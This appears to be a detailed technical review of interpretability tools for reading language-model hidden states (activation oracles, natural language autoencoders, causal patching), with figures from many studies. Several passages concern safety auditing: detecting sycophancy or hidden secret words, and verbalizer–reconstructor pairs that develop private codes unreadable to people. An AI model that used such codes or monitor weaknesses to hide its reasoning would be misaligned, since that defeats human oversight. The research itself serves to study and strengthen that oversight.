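In the prediction task, the oracle has to predict tokens next to the ones whose states it receives, so identifying the tokens those states belong to is not enough. The task needs no labels, so any text can supply more examples. The yes/no questions cover properties such as sentiment, verb tense and truth (using the statements Marks and Tegmark wrote for their probes). Two-thirds of these examples contain a single state, because an oracle given a whole sequence of states could often reconstruct the text and classify that instead,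 a shortcut known as text inversion.

More varied data helped. Karvonen and colleagues compared progressively larger mixtures on twelve combinations of model and test, and the full mixture did best on ten. They also trained two oracles for Qwen3-8B on 400,000 examples each, one with 60% text prediction and the other with none. The one with text prediction did better on most tests, even though it was trained on fewer questions and answers. Training takes little compute, about 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 for Llama 3.3 70B.

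The oracles clearly beat untrained models, which scored close to chance, on seven classification datasets outside the oracles' training data. Training may add less than this gap suggests, because Karvonen and colleagues think the prompt format was the main reason the untrained models failed.

### Better questions, more layers

The first oracles often gave vague answers. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites tests of the Qwen3 oracles in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem partly to the LatentQA data, in which many questions ask for details of a complicated instruction that may be hard to recover from the hidden states. If the hidden states don't contain those details, training rewards the oracle for guessing well, and a vague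 answer is often the safest guess.

Bauer and colleagues replaced these questions with ones about the inspected model's own reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a passage of that reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but possibly answerable from the hidden states there. Bauer and colleagues also used the model's own reasoning instead of web text for the prediction task, took states from several layers and doubled the strength of the injection.

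AObench, a set of eleven tests, was built to measure the effect. In one test, the oracle has to predict what answer the model would give if someone interrupted its reasoning, and in another, whether the model is about to backtrack. The scores are adjusted for chance. All the oracles read activations from Qwen3-8B and had the same amount of training.

| Change to the original recipe | AObench score |
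|---|---|
| None | 0.244 |
| New questions and answers | 0.310 |
| Model's own reasoning for text prediction | 0.274 |
| States from layer 22 instead of 18 | Gain of 0.025 |
| States from layers 21 to 25 | Gain of about 0.05 |
| All four changes | 0.435 |

The new questions produced the largest gain. The separate gains from the questions, the reasoning text and the layers add up to less than the full improvement of 0.191. Stronger injection explains some of the rest, and the changes may also reinforce one another.

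Despite the higher score, Bauer and colleagues call the gains in capability marginal and emphasise that the new oracle is easier to use. For example, its score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205. They also trained oracles on narrow tasks. These could match linear probes but never clearly beat them, so a probe is still a strong option for someone who already knows what to look for and has labelled examples.

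Later oracles receive states from even more layers. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses a method by Choi and colleagues that copies the states from every layer of the inspected model into the corresponding layers of the oracle.

### From a state to text and back

All of these oracles depend on questions or nearby text for training. A natural language autoencoder instead uses the hidden state itself as the training target. One model, the verbalizer, describes the state in words. A second model, the reconstructor, receives only that description and produces an estimate of the state. If the estimate is close to the original, the description must have contained a lot of information about the state.

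Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make the verbalizer and the reconstructor from copies of the inspected model. The verbalizer gets a prompt to describe a vector. One special token in the prompt has its input vector replaced by the hidden state, multiplied by a fixed number. The verbalizer then writes a description of four or five snippets. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to $\ell$, the layer the state came from. Its input is the description, and a final linear map converts its hidden state at the last token into an estimate of the original state.

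With $V_\phi$ for the verbalizer, $R_\theta$ for the reconstructor and $z$ for the description, the quantity to minimise is the average squared distance between the original state and the rebuilt one:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V_\phi(\cdot \mid h)} \left[\, \|h - R_\theta(z)\|^2 \,\right]$$

To make this number easier to interpret, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues convert it into the fraction of variance explained:

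$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\, \|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average hidden state. A reconstructor that always outputs $\bar{h}$, regardless of the description, has an FVE of 0, and a perfect reconstructor has an FVE of 1.

Training can't start from plain copies because the untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, so the researchers give both models a warm start. They cut texts off at random points, record the hidden state at the last token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarise each text up to the cut. They ask Claude for the features that a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the state, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

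After the warm start, the two models train together without summaries, but they need different methods. The reconstructor outputs a vector that varies smoothly with its parameters, so once the verbalizer has written a description, ordinary regression can be used to calculate how to adjust each parameter to bring the rebuilt state closer to the original.

The verbalizer's parameters affect the error only through the words it samples. A word is either chosen or not, so there is no smooth path from the error back through the text. Reinforcement learning gets around this by scoring complete descriptions. The reward is higher when the reconstruction is closer:

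$$r(h, z) = -\|h - R_\theta(z)\|^2$$

For the open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same state, and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose four descriptions of the state above "Visual Basic" lead to squared errors of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The average is 0.3, so training makes the first description more likely and the last less likely.

Training also penalizes the verbalizer if its word choices drift too far from those it made just after the warm start. Without a constraint like this, the two models could develop a code that people can't read. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs ended in garbled text even as the FVE rose.

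For three Claude models, joint training brought the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8, which still leaves a sizeable error. At 0.7, the squared error is 30% of the squared error from always predicting the average state, so the typical distance between the reconstructed and actual states is $\sqrt{0.3}$, or about 55%, of that baseline's. The descriptions also became more informative, though not always by much. On one set of classification questions, accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

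In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) widened the verbalizer's input. Their version for Qwen3-8B receives states from 28 layers, along with a weighted mix of states from earlier tokens, but the reconstructor still rebuilds only the state at layer 24. The wider input helped most with concepts that are easier to read from early layers.

### Asking a question or reading a description

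| | Activation oracle | Natural language autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Training target | Known answers and nearby text | The hidden state |
| What the user provides | States and a question | A state |
| Output | An answer to the question | A general description |
| Typical injection | Added after the second layer | Replaces an input vector |

An oracle is useful when the user has a specific question. If asked which company a hidden state refers to, it will usually name one. But the question also hints at what is relevant, as when it mentions Microsoft. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question could shift the scores by 10% in either direction.

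The autoencoder gets no such hint, so a mention of Microsoft in its description is stronger evidence. It is also useful when researchers don't know what to ask. But they can't direct it, so the description may leave out the property they care about.

Autoencoders also take much more compute than oracles. For Gemma 3 27B, joint training alone took 576 GPU-hours (a day and a half on 16 GPUs), compared with 90 GPU-hours for the larger Llama model's oracle. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a long conversation is impractical.

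The two approaches can be combined. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tuned verbalizers from different stages of training on the LatentQA questions. All the resulting oracles beat one made directly from Claude Opus 4.6, but more reinforcement learning did not reliably improve the oracle, and sometimes the warm start alone worked better. Training on nearby text first often worked just as well and took less compute. These results are only weak evidence that learning to reconstruct states teaches a general skill at reading them.

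*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) proposes another combination, in which a model writes a description without seeing any question and a later stage evaluates it. A 4-billion-parameter reader outperformed readers built from larger models on those models' states. So a reader may not need to start as a copy of the inspected model, as oracles and autoencoders usually do.

### Why a low loss doesn't make a description true

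Training rewards an oracle for giving the expected answer, regardless of how it arrives at it. Like any reader model, an oracle can infer "Microsoft" from "Visual Basic" on its own, and the loss for that answer is the same whether or not the inspected model had made the connection.

Even an oracle with the lowest possible loss would sometimes be wrong. It would assign each answer the probability that it is right, given the state and patterns in the training data. If a state shows only that a text is about a software company, and 60% of such training examples are about Microsoft, the oracle would give Microsoft a probability of 0.6. The user would see only the word "Microsoft", stated as confidently as any other answer. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracles often answer when their confidence is low, because they were not trained to express uncertainty.

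An oracle's failure to report a concept also doesn't prove that the concept is absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between a concept's presence in a hidden state and an oracle's ability to put it into words, and describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts.

The autoencoder's objective looks stricter because the description has to carry enough information to rebuild the state. But as Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue, a text can identify a state without describing it correctly. Imagine a verbalizer that writes "Apple" whenever the right word is "Microsoft", and "Microsoft" whenever it is "Apple". If the reconstructor learns to undo the swap, it rebuilds exactly the same vectors as before. The same holds for any reversible rewriting $\pi$ of the descriptions:

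$$\|h - R(\pi^{-1}(\pi(z)))\|^2 = \|h - R(z)\|^2$$

The loss therefore doesn't distinguish true descriptions from systematically false ones. In practice, such a swap is unlikely because both models begin with ordinary English and are penalized for drifting from this warm start. But the warm start and penalty also tie the verbalizer to Claude's summaries, which are guesses about what a model might represent, based on the text without access to the hidden states.

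Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for hidden codes by shuffling the snippets, paraphrasing them and translating them into French. Each change reduced the FVE only slightly, so the reconstructor was mostly using the snippets' ordinary meaning. This is good evidence against a code based on wording or order, but the tests would not detect the Apple and Microsoft swap, which survives translation. The researchers also found that verbalizers made false claims about the source text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training even as reconstruction improved.

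The verbalizer's text can also omit information that the original state represented, because the reconstructor is a copy of the inspected model and may infer what is missing. If the verbalizer writes "Visual Basic", the reconstructor may infer "Microsoft" and include it in the rebuilt state. Training then gives the verbalizer little reward for mentioning the company, even if the original state represented it. Repeating the source text could also work very well for rebuilding a hidden state, but it would tell a researcher nothing new. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw some verbatim quotation, but it did not dominate.

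Descriptions can lose useful content as reconstruction improves. Bazzani and Mossing tracked their autoencoders through 500 rounds of reinforcement learning. All test scores rose sharply in the first 100 rounds. After that, the reconstructions kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing the period in which a book was written and the methods Qwen3-8B might be using to solve maths problems. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details more useful for rebuilding the state may have replaced this information.

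They also tried rewarding truth directly, using a language model to check the descriptions against the source text. Using this reward throughout training made the descriptions vague and hedged. Adding it only for 50 further rounds at the end made the checkable claims substantially more accurate. But the language model could check only claims that the text confirmed or contradicted, so it couldn't check claims about what the text leaves out, which are the main reason to read a hidden state.

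## Does the reader's answer come from the hidden state?

A reader model can correctly answer "Microsoft" even if the inspected model never connected the company with Visual Basic. Many tests of activation transfer can't show where such an answer came from.

### Other routes to a correct answer

In text inversion, the reader recovers some of the input text from the hidden state and answers from that text alone. Anyone with the prompt could do the same, so we learn nothing new about the inspected model from the answer. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested the public activation oracles for Qwen3 models in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) and concluded that text inversion explained many of the apparent successes. Oracles are trained mostly to predict tokens near a given state, so they get a lot of practice at recovering text.

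The reader can also supply the answer from its own knowledge, often after recovering a name such as "Visual Basic" from the state.

Luck matters when the scoring allows many attempts, as in the comparison of Patchscopes with probes, where a hit at any target layer counted as a success. Suppose each output has a 2% chance of containing the answer by accident. With 32 layers and independent outputs, the chance of at least one hit is

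$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^{32} \approx 0.48$$

If there are only ten plausible answers and each output names one at random, the chance rises to 97%. Neighbouring layers tend to produce similar text, so real outputs are not independent and the true figures are probably lower.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) report both kinds of scoring in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*. On Llama 3.1 8B, Patchscopes named an athlete's sport 73% of the time with all 32 target layers, averaged over 15 source layers, and 16% of the time with one source layer and one target layer. Fewer chances for a lucky answer may not explain the whole drop, because that single target layer may also be a poor place to insert a state. A fairer test would choose the target layer on separate data, or give the baseline the same number of attempts.

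### Taking the hidden state away

Li and colleagues checked whether a reader needs hidden states to do well on the usual tests. They used six fact-recall tasks from earlier work, such as naming a country's currency or a star's constellation. They compared Patchscopes and a reader trained on the LatentQA data with an ordinary copy of the same model, which received the input text and the question but no hidden states.

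| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Trained reader | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |

The averages hide differences between tasks. On Llama, the trained reader was significantly better on the two tasks about athletes and significantly worse at matching foods to countries. The scoring put the text-only model at a disadvantage, because it checked only the first 20 tokens for the answer and ordinary chat models tend to be wordy.

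The trained reader could learn which athlete or country the text was about only from the hidden states, so these results don't show that it ignored them. But the tasks can't distinguish a reader that finds the currency in the state from one that finds only the country's name there.

Li and colleagues tested whether hidden states contain enough of the text for the second explanation to work. They trained a copy of Llama 3 on 8.8 million web passages to rebuild each passage from its hidden states at layer 15. They then used it to rebuild the inputs of the fact-recall tasks and gave only the rebuilt text to an ordinary Llama 3, whose accuracy again averaged 0.64. Rebuilding text from a single state worked much less well. The resulting answers fell far short of Patchscopes on athletes and constellations, although Patchscopes had 32 attempts per state. The experiment shows that readers could rely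 on text inversion, but it doesn't establish that they do.

Evidence on activation oracles is mixed. Bauer and colleagues trained a text-only counterpart to an oracle, giving it all the text up to the relevant point instead of the hidden states. It performed about as well as the oracle in an early run, but they consider this result too uncertain to be strong evidence. If the result held up, an oracle could still show which states contain a piece of information, but it would have no advantage over the text-only model as a monitor.

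One of their other tests favours the oracle, which had to explain why Qwen3-8B was about to backtrack in its reasoning. With the last 50 hidden states, the original oracle scored 2.10 out of 5, more than Qwen3-8B scored when it answered the same question from the full text. With only the final state, the oracle scored 1.26. Qwen3-8B had no extra training, so part of the oracle's lead may come from its training and not from the states.

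Bauer and colleagues' benchmark also includes a control that places the same tokens in different contexts. An oracle that only identifies those tokens would give the same answer each time, so a different answer shows that the oracle uses other information. That information could still be earlier text that attention carried forward.

### Facts about people who don't exist

To separate the inspected model's knowledge from the reader's, Li and colleagues invented people and gave each a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on biographies of these people and interviews with them, then gave its hidden states to readers that had not been trained on this material.

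The dataset, PersonaQA, has three versions. In the original, the attributes fit stereotypes about the names, so a reader can often guess a person's country. The shuffled version breaks this link by reassigning the attributes. In the Fantasy version, even the attributes are made up. The table gives accuracy averaged over the six attributes. For its last two rows, the researchers used a larger Fantasy dataset and trained the reader on the facts as well.

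| Facts | Who learned them | Text only | Patchscopes | Trained reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Inspected model | 15.2% | 22.7% | 32.7% |
| Shuffled | Inspected model | 1.2% | 11.8% | 3.5% |
| Fantasy | Inspected model | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fantasy, larger set | Both models | – | 35.0% | 24.0% |
| Fantasy, larger set | Reader only | – | 37.2% | 27.0% |

The trained reader named the right country for 72% of people on the original facts, but for only 3% on the shuffled facts. When the states came from a model that had learned the shuffled facts, the readers' answers matched the original attributes more often than the shuffled ones. The readers' answers were apparently based on the names. Most of the 11.8% for Patchscopes came from sports and board games, which Li and colleagues attribute to chance, since there are few common answers and Patchscopes had many attempts.

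The zeros for the Fantasy facts are striking because the inspected model had learned them. But the test is unusually hard, since a reader that has never encountered an invented word would have to spell it out from the vector. The states may also contain little about a person's attributes. On the larger dataset, where each attribute had at most ten possible values, a linear probe averaged only 25%.

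Once the reader had been trained on the same facts, its accuracy rose to 24%, close to the probe's. The reverse test, in the last row, makes it unlikely that the reader had only been missing the right vocabulary. In that test, the inspected model was an ordinary Llama 3 that had never been trained on the invented facts, so a reader that relied only on the hidden state should have scored zero. Instead, the readers scored slightly higher than when the inspected model had been trained on the facts. Guessing among a few possible values could explain some of these scores, but training the inspected model on the facts made no visible difference.

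A better test would use questions on which the two models disagree. Li and colleagues suggest checking whether the reader changes its answer when it receives the other model's states. Another way to rule out both text inversion and the reader's own knowledge is to use models trained to hint at a secret word without ever writing it. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* notes that rebuilding the text can then only produce a wrong answer, and that with 20 possible words, an oracle without hidden states could be right at most 5% of the time. The four oracles tested in that paper were right on 17% to 65% of samples, depending on the oracle and how it had to answer.

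### What activation oracles recover

Karvonen and colleagues built their own version of the shuffled PersonaQA data, with 100 invented people, and fine-tuned several models on it. A fine-tuned model read only "My name is" and a name, and the oracle then answered questions such as "What is this person's favorite food?" The oracle had been trained on states from the original model, not the fine-tuned copy.

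On the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% for a reader without oracle training to about 14% with the full training data. On Claude Haiku 3.5 it reached 35%, but the choice of training data made no clear difference there. The researchers had shuffled the attributes, so neither the name nor general knowledge should help. The gain on the open models is therefore evidence that oracles can extract facts stored only in the inspected model's weights, although the oracles still got about six out of seven answers wrong on those models.

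It is unclear how well a perfect reader would have done. A probe could have given a rough ceiling, but many attribute values belonged to only three to five people, too few to train one. Karvonen and colleagues cite the probe's 25% in the earlier study, which used different data. They also found that the fine-tuned models answered more than 80% of open-ended questions about the people correctly, but did little better than chance on yes/no questions about the same facts. The models may not have encoded the facts robustly. If so, 14% could be a large share of what the states contained.

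### Right theme, wrong details

Readers also confabulate, making specific claims that the hidden state does not support. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied this in the natural language autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract checkable claims from the autoencoder's descriptions and compare each one with the source text. Claims about themes were more often correct than claims about names or quotations. For a passage about Korean historical records, the description named a particular chronicle, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", which the passage didn't mention. Like this one, most of the false claims were related to the text.

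They recommend giving more weight to themes than to details, and more weight to claims that recur. When they generated descriptions for each of the last ten tokens of a text, claims that appeared at several tokens were more likely to be true. However, neighbouring states hold much of the same information and could lead the verbalizer to make the same mistake, so recurrence is not independent confirmation.

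An activation oracle can also give a false answer based on a hint in its question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked one of their own oracles about a model's response to a request for help bypassing electronic locks. The oracle gave a false explanation about memorable brand names.

Better training reduces confabulation but doesn't eliminate it. Bauer and colleagues changed the training recipe and raised the oracle's score for avoiding false details from 68.8% to 84.6%. Giving the oracle states from more tokens also helped, perhaps because the relevant information is spread across them.

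Researchers can check claims about the source text by reading it, but they can't check claims about what the model is doing with the text that way. A good reconstruction doesn't confirm those claims either, because a description can identify a state without describing it correctly. Šekrst and Geld give the example of a description that links a state to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and includes the claim that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to recover the state from the list of words alone, in which case deleting the claim about softening bad news wouldn't change the reconstruction score.

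An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues seems at first to count against this. Deleting a true claim from a description usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But deleting a false claim related to the text did more harm than deleting an unrelated false claim. Šekrst and Geld reply that this order is expected if the score measures closeness to the right vector, and that true claims tend to be the closest. They add that if training favoured true claims, false ones should have become rarer, but their rate stayed about the same. The deletion results were also noisy, and all the deleted claims were about the text.

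Explanatory claims still have some value under this argument. Šekrst and Geld accept that changing such a claim can alter the reconstruction, and that adding the difference between the original and altered reconstructions to the model's hidden states can even change its behaviour. They propose reporting the identifying and explanatory parts of a description separately, and treating the explanatory parts as hypotheses until researchers have tested them with an intervention.

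### Testing one claim at a time

A high score for a whole description can hide many unsupported claims. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measures the contribution of each claim. If $h$ is the hidden state and $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction from description $z$, the score is

$$s(z) = \frac{\cos(\hat{h}, h) - f}{1 - f}, \qquad \Delta(c) = s(z) - s(z_{\neg c})$$

Here $f$ is the average similarity between reconstructions and the wrong hidden states, so a score of 0 means chance performance and 1 means perfect reconstruction. The description $z_{\neg c}$ is $z$ with claim $c$ replaced by a false alternative. If $\Delta(c)$ exceeds a chosen threshold, the reconstruction depends on the claim.

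Dingeto applied this test to a public autoencoder for Qwen 2.5 7B. The descriptions scored 0.84, but replacing a specific claim lowered the score by more than 0.05 for only 2.1% of the 1,517 claims. The 2.1% is a lower bound because the test is not very sensitive. In a related check, it detected a topic known to be in the state only 28% of the time.

Probes on the same model recovered the general topic about three times as accurately as specific facts, so many of the details may be missing from the hidden state. This would help explain why descriptions tend to get themes right and details wrong. A verbalizer that has learned to write specific descriptions may fill the gaps with plausible guesses.

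Dingeto also trained small autoencoders on template texts with known content. In all five standard runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, in which the reconstruction relied on false wording. This resembles the hypothetical verbalizer that swaps "Apple" and "Microsoft", so the problem does occur, at least in small models. A second reconstructor, trained without access to the pair's descriptions, exposed the codes. Between 53% and 89% of the coded claims affected the reconstruction under the original reconstructor, compared with 8% to 23% under the second.

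The remedy that worked in these experiments was to train the inspected model differently. Dingeto added linear predictors during training to help keep chosen content decodable, so that a newly trained probe can check a reader's claims about that content. On Pythia-160M, a small open model, such a probe separated true claims from false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 for a probe on a model without the extra training. An adversary then inserted false words into the descriptions, chosen to keep the reconstruction score high. The probe's AUROC was still 0.95 on the specially trained model but fell to 0.51 on the ordinary one.

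The protection covers only the chosen content, and the probe had no advantage on other words. Developers would have to build the protection in during training and maintain it, because further training without the predictors soon erodes it. The claims in this test were about which words had appeared in the recent text, which an auditor could check by reading that text. Whether the method works for latent content is still unknown.

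### Rebuilding the text on purpose

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* makes text inversion an explicit step. The reader tries to rebuild the source text without seeing a question, and a separate model then answers questions from the rebuilt text alone. An auditor can check whether a detail in an answer was already in the rebuilt text or was added by the second model.

One test used 250 one-sentence summaries of patient notes, each giving the patient's name, age, sex, main complaint and a key finding. Readers trained to answer questions directly gave a wrong name for 87% to 99% of patients, compared with 10% for the two-step method. But the two-step method gave the right name for 3%, compared with up to 9% for the other readers, so it gave fewer wrong names because it left names out. It identified the key finding in 12% of cases, compared with at most 4% for the others. It got the patient's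 sex right 70% of the time, no better than a model with no information about the patient, while the other readers were almost always right.

For many purposes, leaving out a name is better than inventing one. But the method is designed to recover information stated in the text, so it helps little with information that the text omits.

### Measuring a reader's confidence

A reader's wording rarely shows how likely its answer is to be right. The probabilities it gives to possible answers can be more informative, even when the answers themselves look useless. In one test, an oracle for Qwen3-8B was asked whether the model was being sycophantic. Its accuracy was 0.50, the same as guessing, but Bauer and colleagues found that its AUROC was 0.83. The oracle answered "No" to almost everything, yet it usually gave "Yes" a higher probability when the model was being sycophantic than when it wasn't.

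Suppose an oracle gives "Yes" a probability of 0.3 for every sycophantic reply and 0.1 for every other reply. It always answers "No", so on a balanced test it is right half the time. But a threshold of 0.2 on this probability would classify every reply correctly. Earlier reports of near-chance accuracy therefore underestimated these oracles. An auditor would still need labelled examples to choose the threshold, and a high AUROC doesn't rule out text inversion.

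For free-text answers, an auditor needs a calibrated confidence score, meaning that answers with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* compares five ways to get such a score on the secret-word game, using four oracles and 6,000 samples for each method.

Asking the oracle for a number from 0 to 100 was useless. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and another was more confident on average when it was wrong. The most reliable method for free text was agreement sampling, which asks the same question 20 times with some randomness and uses the share of the most common answer as the confidence:

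$$c = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20} \mathbf{1}[a_i = \hat{a}]$$

$a_i$ is the answer in sample $i$, and $\hat{a}$ is the most common answer. In two cases where the secret word was "blue", an oracle's stated confidence was 100%, once for a correct answer and once for an incorrect one. Agreement was 75% for the correct answer and 10% for the incorrect one. The amount of randomness affects how well agreement matches accuracy, but five secret words with known answers were enough to tune the randomness.

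If the auditor can list the possible answers, scoring each candidate directly works better still. This raised accuracy from 41% to 65% on the Qwen3-8B oracle and from 22% to 59% on the Gemma 2 9B oracle. Across the four oracles, the resulting confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96. In free text, generic words such as "secret" and "password" had often displaced the right answer. The oracles therefore had more information than their written answers showed. An auditor looking for an unknown hidden goal can't use this method, because they have no list of candidates to score.

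Agreement between samples can also be used to filter answers. In the secret-word game, Bauer and colleagues sampled the oracle ten times per item and kept only the items where at least eight samples agreed. This raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3% but kept only 19.4% of the items. The filtered oracle therefore gave about 18 correct answers per 100 items, compared with about 47 without the filter.

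The secret-word game suits this method because the reader can get the word only from the hidden state. In other tasks, agreement shows only that the reader is consistent. A reader trained on the fact that Microsoft made Visual Basic could answer "Microsoft" ten times out of ten, even if the inspected model had never linked the two.

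## Causal patching: how it works and how it misleads

A reader model's answer doesn't show whether the inspected model uses the information. Causal patching tests this by overwriting a hidden state, as Patchscopes does, and checking whether the inspected model's own answer changes.

A patch shows that one particular change to a state caused one particular change in the output. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says that patching allows researchers to make "definitive causal claims", but that is true only of this narrow claim. Concluding that the model works this way when nobody intervenes requires a further inference, and most of the errors below occur there.

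### Measuring the effect of a patch

Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, explain the method with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". Researchers usually call the first prompt clean and the second corrupted. A patch then takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its hidden states.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record its answer.
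3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one hidden state, such as the one at the last token of "Colosseum" in layer 10, with the saved state from the matching place. The later layers run as usual.

If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, the later layers respond to something in that state. The usual measure is the logit difference, the score for one answer minus the score for the other:

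$$\mathrm{LD} = z_{\text{Paris}} - z_{\text{Rome}} = \ln \frac{p(\text{Paris})}{p(\text{Rome})}$$

Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, so Paris is about 20 times as likely as Rome. In the corrupted run it is −1, so Rome is about 2.7 times as likely as Paris. If the patch raises it to 2, the fraction recovered is

$$\frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{2 - (-1)}{3 - (-1)} = 0.75$$

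A patch with no effect scores 0, and one that fully restores the clean result scores 1.

Repeating this for every state shows where the relevant information sits, but each state needs its own run. A ten-token prompt in a 32-layer model has 320 states. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the derivatives of the logit difference:

$$\Delta \mathrm{LD} \approx (h_{\text{clean}} - h_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \frac{\partial\, \mathrm{LD}}{\partial h}$$

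The estimate assumes that the output changes in proportion to the change in the state, so researchers check the most promising states with exact patches.

The corrupted prompt determines which information patching can detect. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are both landmarks in European capitals, so a state that encodes only that the answer is a city will be much the same in both runs, and copying it will have little effect. For multiple-choice questions, *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) uses two kinds of corrupted prompt. One changes the symbol of the correct option and the other changes its content, so researchers can study the two separately.

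### Restoring a state or corrupting it

The patch above restores a clean state in a corrupted run. It tests whether that state is sufficient to bring back the answer when everything else comes from the corrupted prompt. Researchers can also do the reverse and put a corrupted state into a clean run to test whether the clean state is necessary. If it is, the model loses the answer even though everything else is intact.

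The two tests can disagree. Suppose that two hidden states, A and B, both carry information about Paris.

| How later layers use A and B | Restore A in the corrupted run | Corrupt A in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | Paris returns | Paris remains |
| They need both | Paris does not return | Paris disappears |

In the first case, A is sufficient but not necessary, and a researcher who only corrupts states would conclude that neither A nor B matters. In the second, A is necessary but not sufficient, and a researcher who only restores states would miss both.

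Papers sometimes confuse necessity with sufficiency. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) restores clean states in corrupted runs to find components that are "causally necessary for correct predictions". A successful restoration is evidence that a component is sufficient, but the component may not be necessary, since it could have a duplicate elsewhere in the model.

### Facts, paths and directions

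Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, an early and influential use of patching, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They added random noise to the vectors for a factual prompt's subject, such as the name of a landmark, and then restored clean states one at a time. Restoring MLP outputs in the middle layers at the subject's last token strongly affected the answer. They took this as evidence that those MLPs recall the fact.

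Causal tracing locates information but doesn't show which later components use it. Path patching narrows the intervention to a single connection between two components. The receiving component gets the sender's output from the other prompt, while the rest of the model gets the original output.

Wang and colleagues used path patching in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023) to study how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "Mary and John went shopping, and John gave some milk to". The right answer is Mary, the name that appears only once. They traced the behaviour to groups of attention heads, the parallel units in an attention layer. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 signal which of the two name positions to ignore. "Name mover" heads in layers 9 to 11 read this signal and copy the other name to the end of the prompt.

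Even path patching is less precise than its name suggests, because existing versions usually change a whole set of paths that share certain connections, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025). One entry in the shared task isolates a single path from the input to the output.

Both methods move entire vectors, which carry many kinds of information at once. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, looks for the part of a vector that carries one variable. It starts with a hypothesis about the algorithm the model uses. It then rotates the hidden state into new coordinates, swaps a few of them between two runs and rotates back:

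$$h' = R^\top \big[(I - D)\,R\,h_{\text{target}} + D\,R\,h_{\text{source}}\big]$$

$R$ is the rotation, and $D$ selects the coordinates to swap. Training adjusts $R$, but not the model, so that each swap produces the output that the hypothesised algorithm would give if that variable changed. The score, interchange accuracy, is the share of swaps on new examples that produce the predicted output.

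Geiger and colleagues tested the method on a small network that receives two pairs of items and decides whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the items match in both pairs or in neither. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) report in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the network carried out an intuitive symbolic computation exactly. Patching individual neurons would not have revealed this, because the computation's variables lay along directions that combine many neurons.

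### Comparing methods on fixed prompts

For years, each research group tested its patching methods on its own prompts. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built a common benchmark, *MIB*, which specifies a corrupted version of every prompt. One part uses a ratio like the fraction recovered to score methods for finding the components behind a behaviour. The other part scores methods for finding a single variable inside a hidden state.

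Distributed alignment search worked best for finding variables. Sparse autoencoders, which learn without labels to split a hidden state into many rarely active features, did no better than the state's ordinary coordinates. Supervision may explain part of this gap, since distributed alignment search trains on the variable that the test measures.

The contest that Arad and colleagues describe used the same benchmark. On the task with two names, they measured how much the behaviour of the selected components differed from that of the full Llama 3.1 8B model, with 0 meaning a perfect match. Attribution patching applied to connections scored 0.01, and a random selection scored 0.74. On hard science questions, attribution patching scored 0.18. An approximation that takes little compute can therefore work very well, though less so on the science questions, which are more realistic.

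One test for variables was to isolate a city's continent from its country and language in the same Llama model. Averaged over layers, interchange accuracy was 53% when researchers copied the whole state, 75% with distributed alignment search, and 83% to 84% with two new versions that add a non-linear step in training. Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible methods may find variables that the model doesn't have, and ask for more controls. A higher score on this benchmark therefore doesn't always mean a better account of the model.

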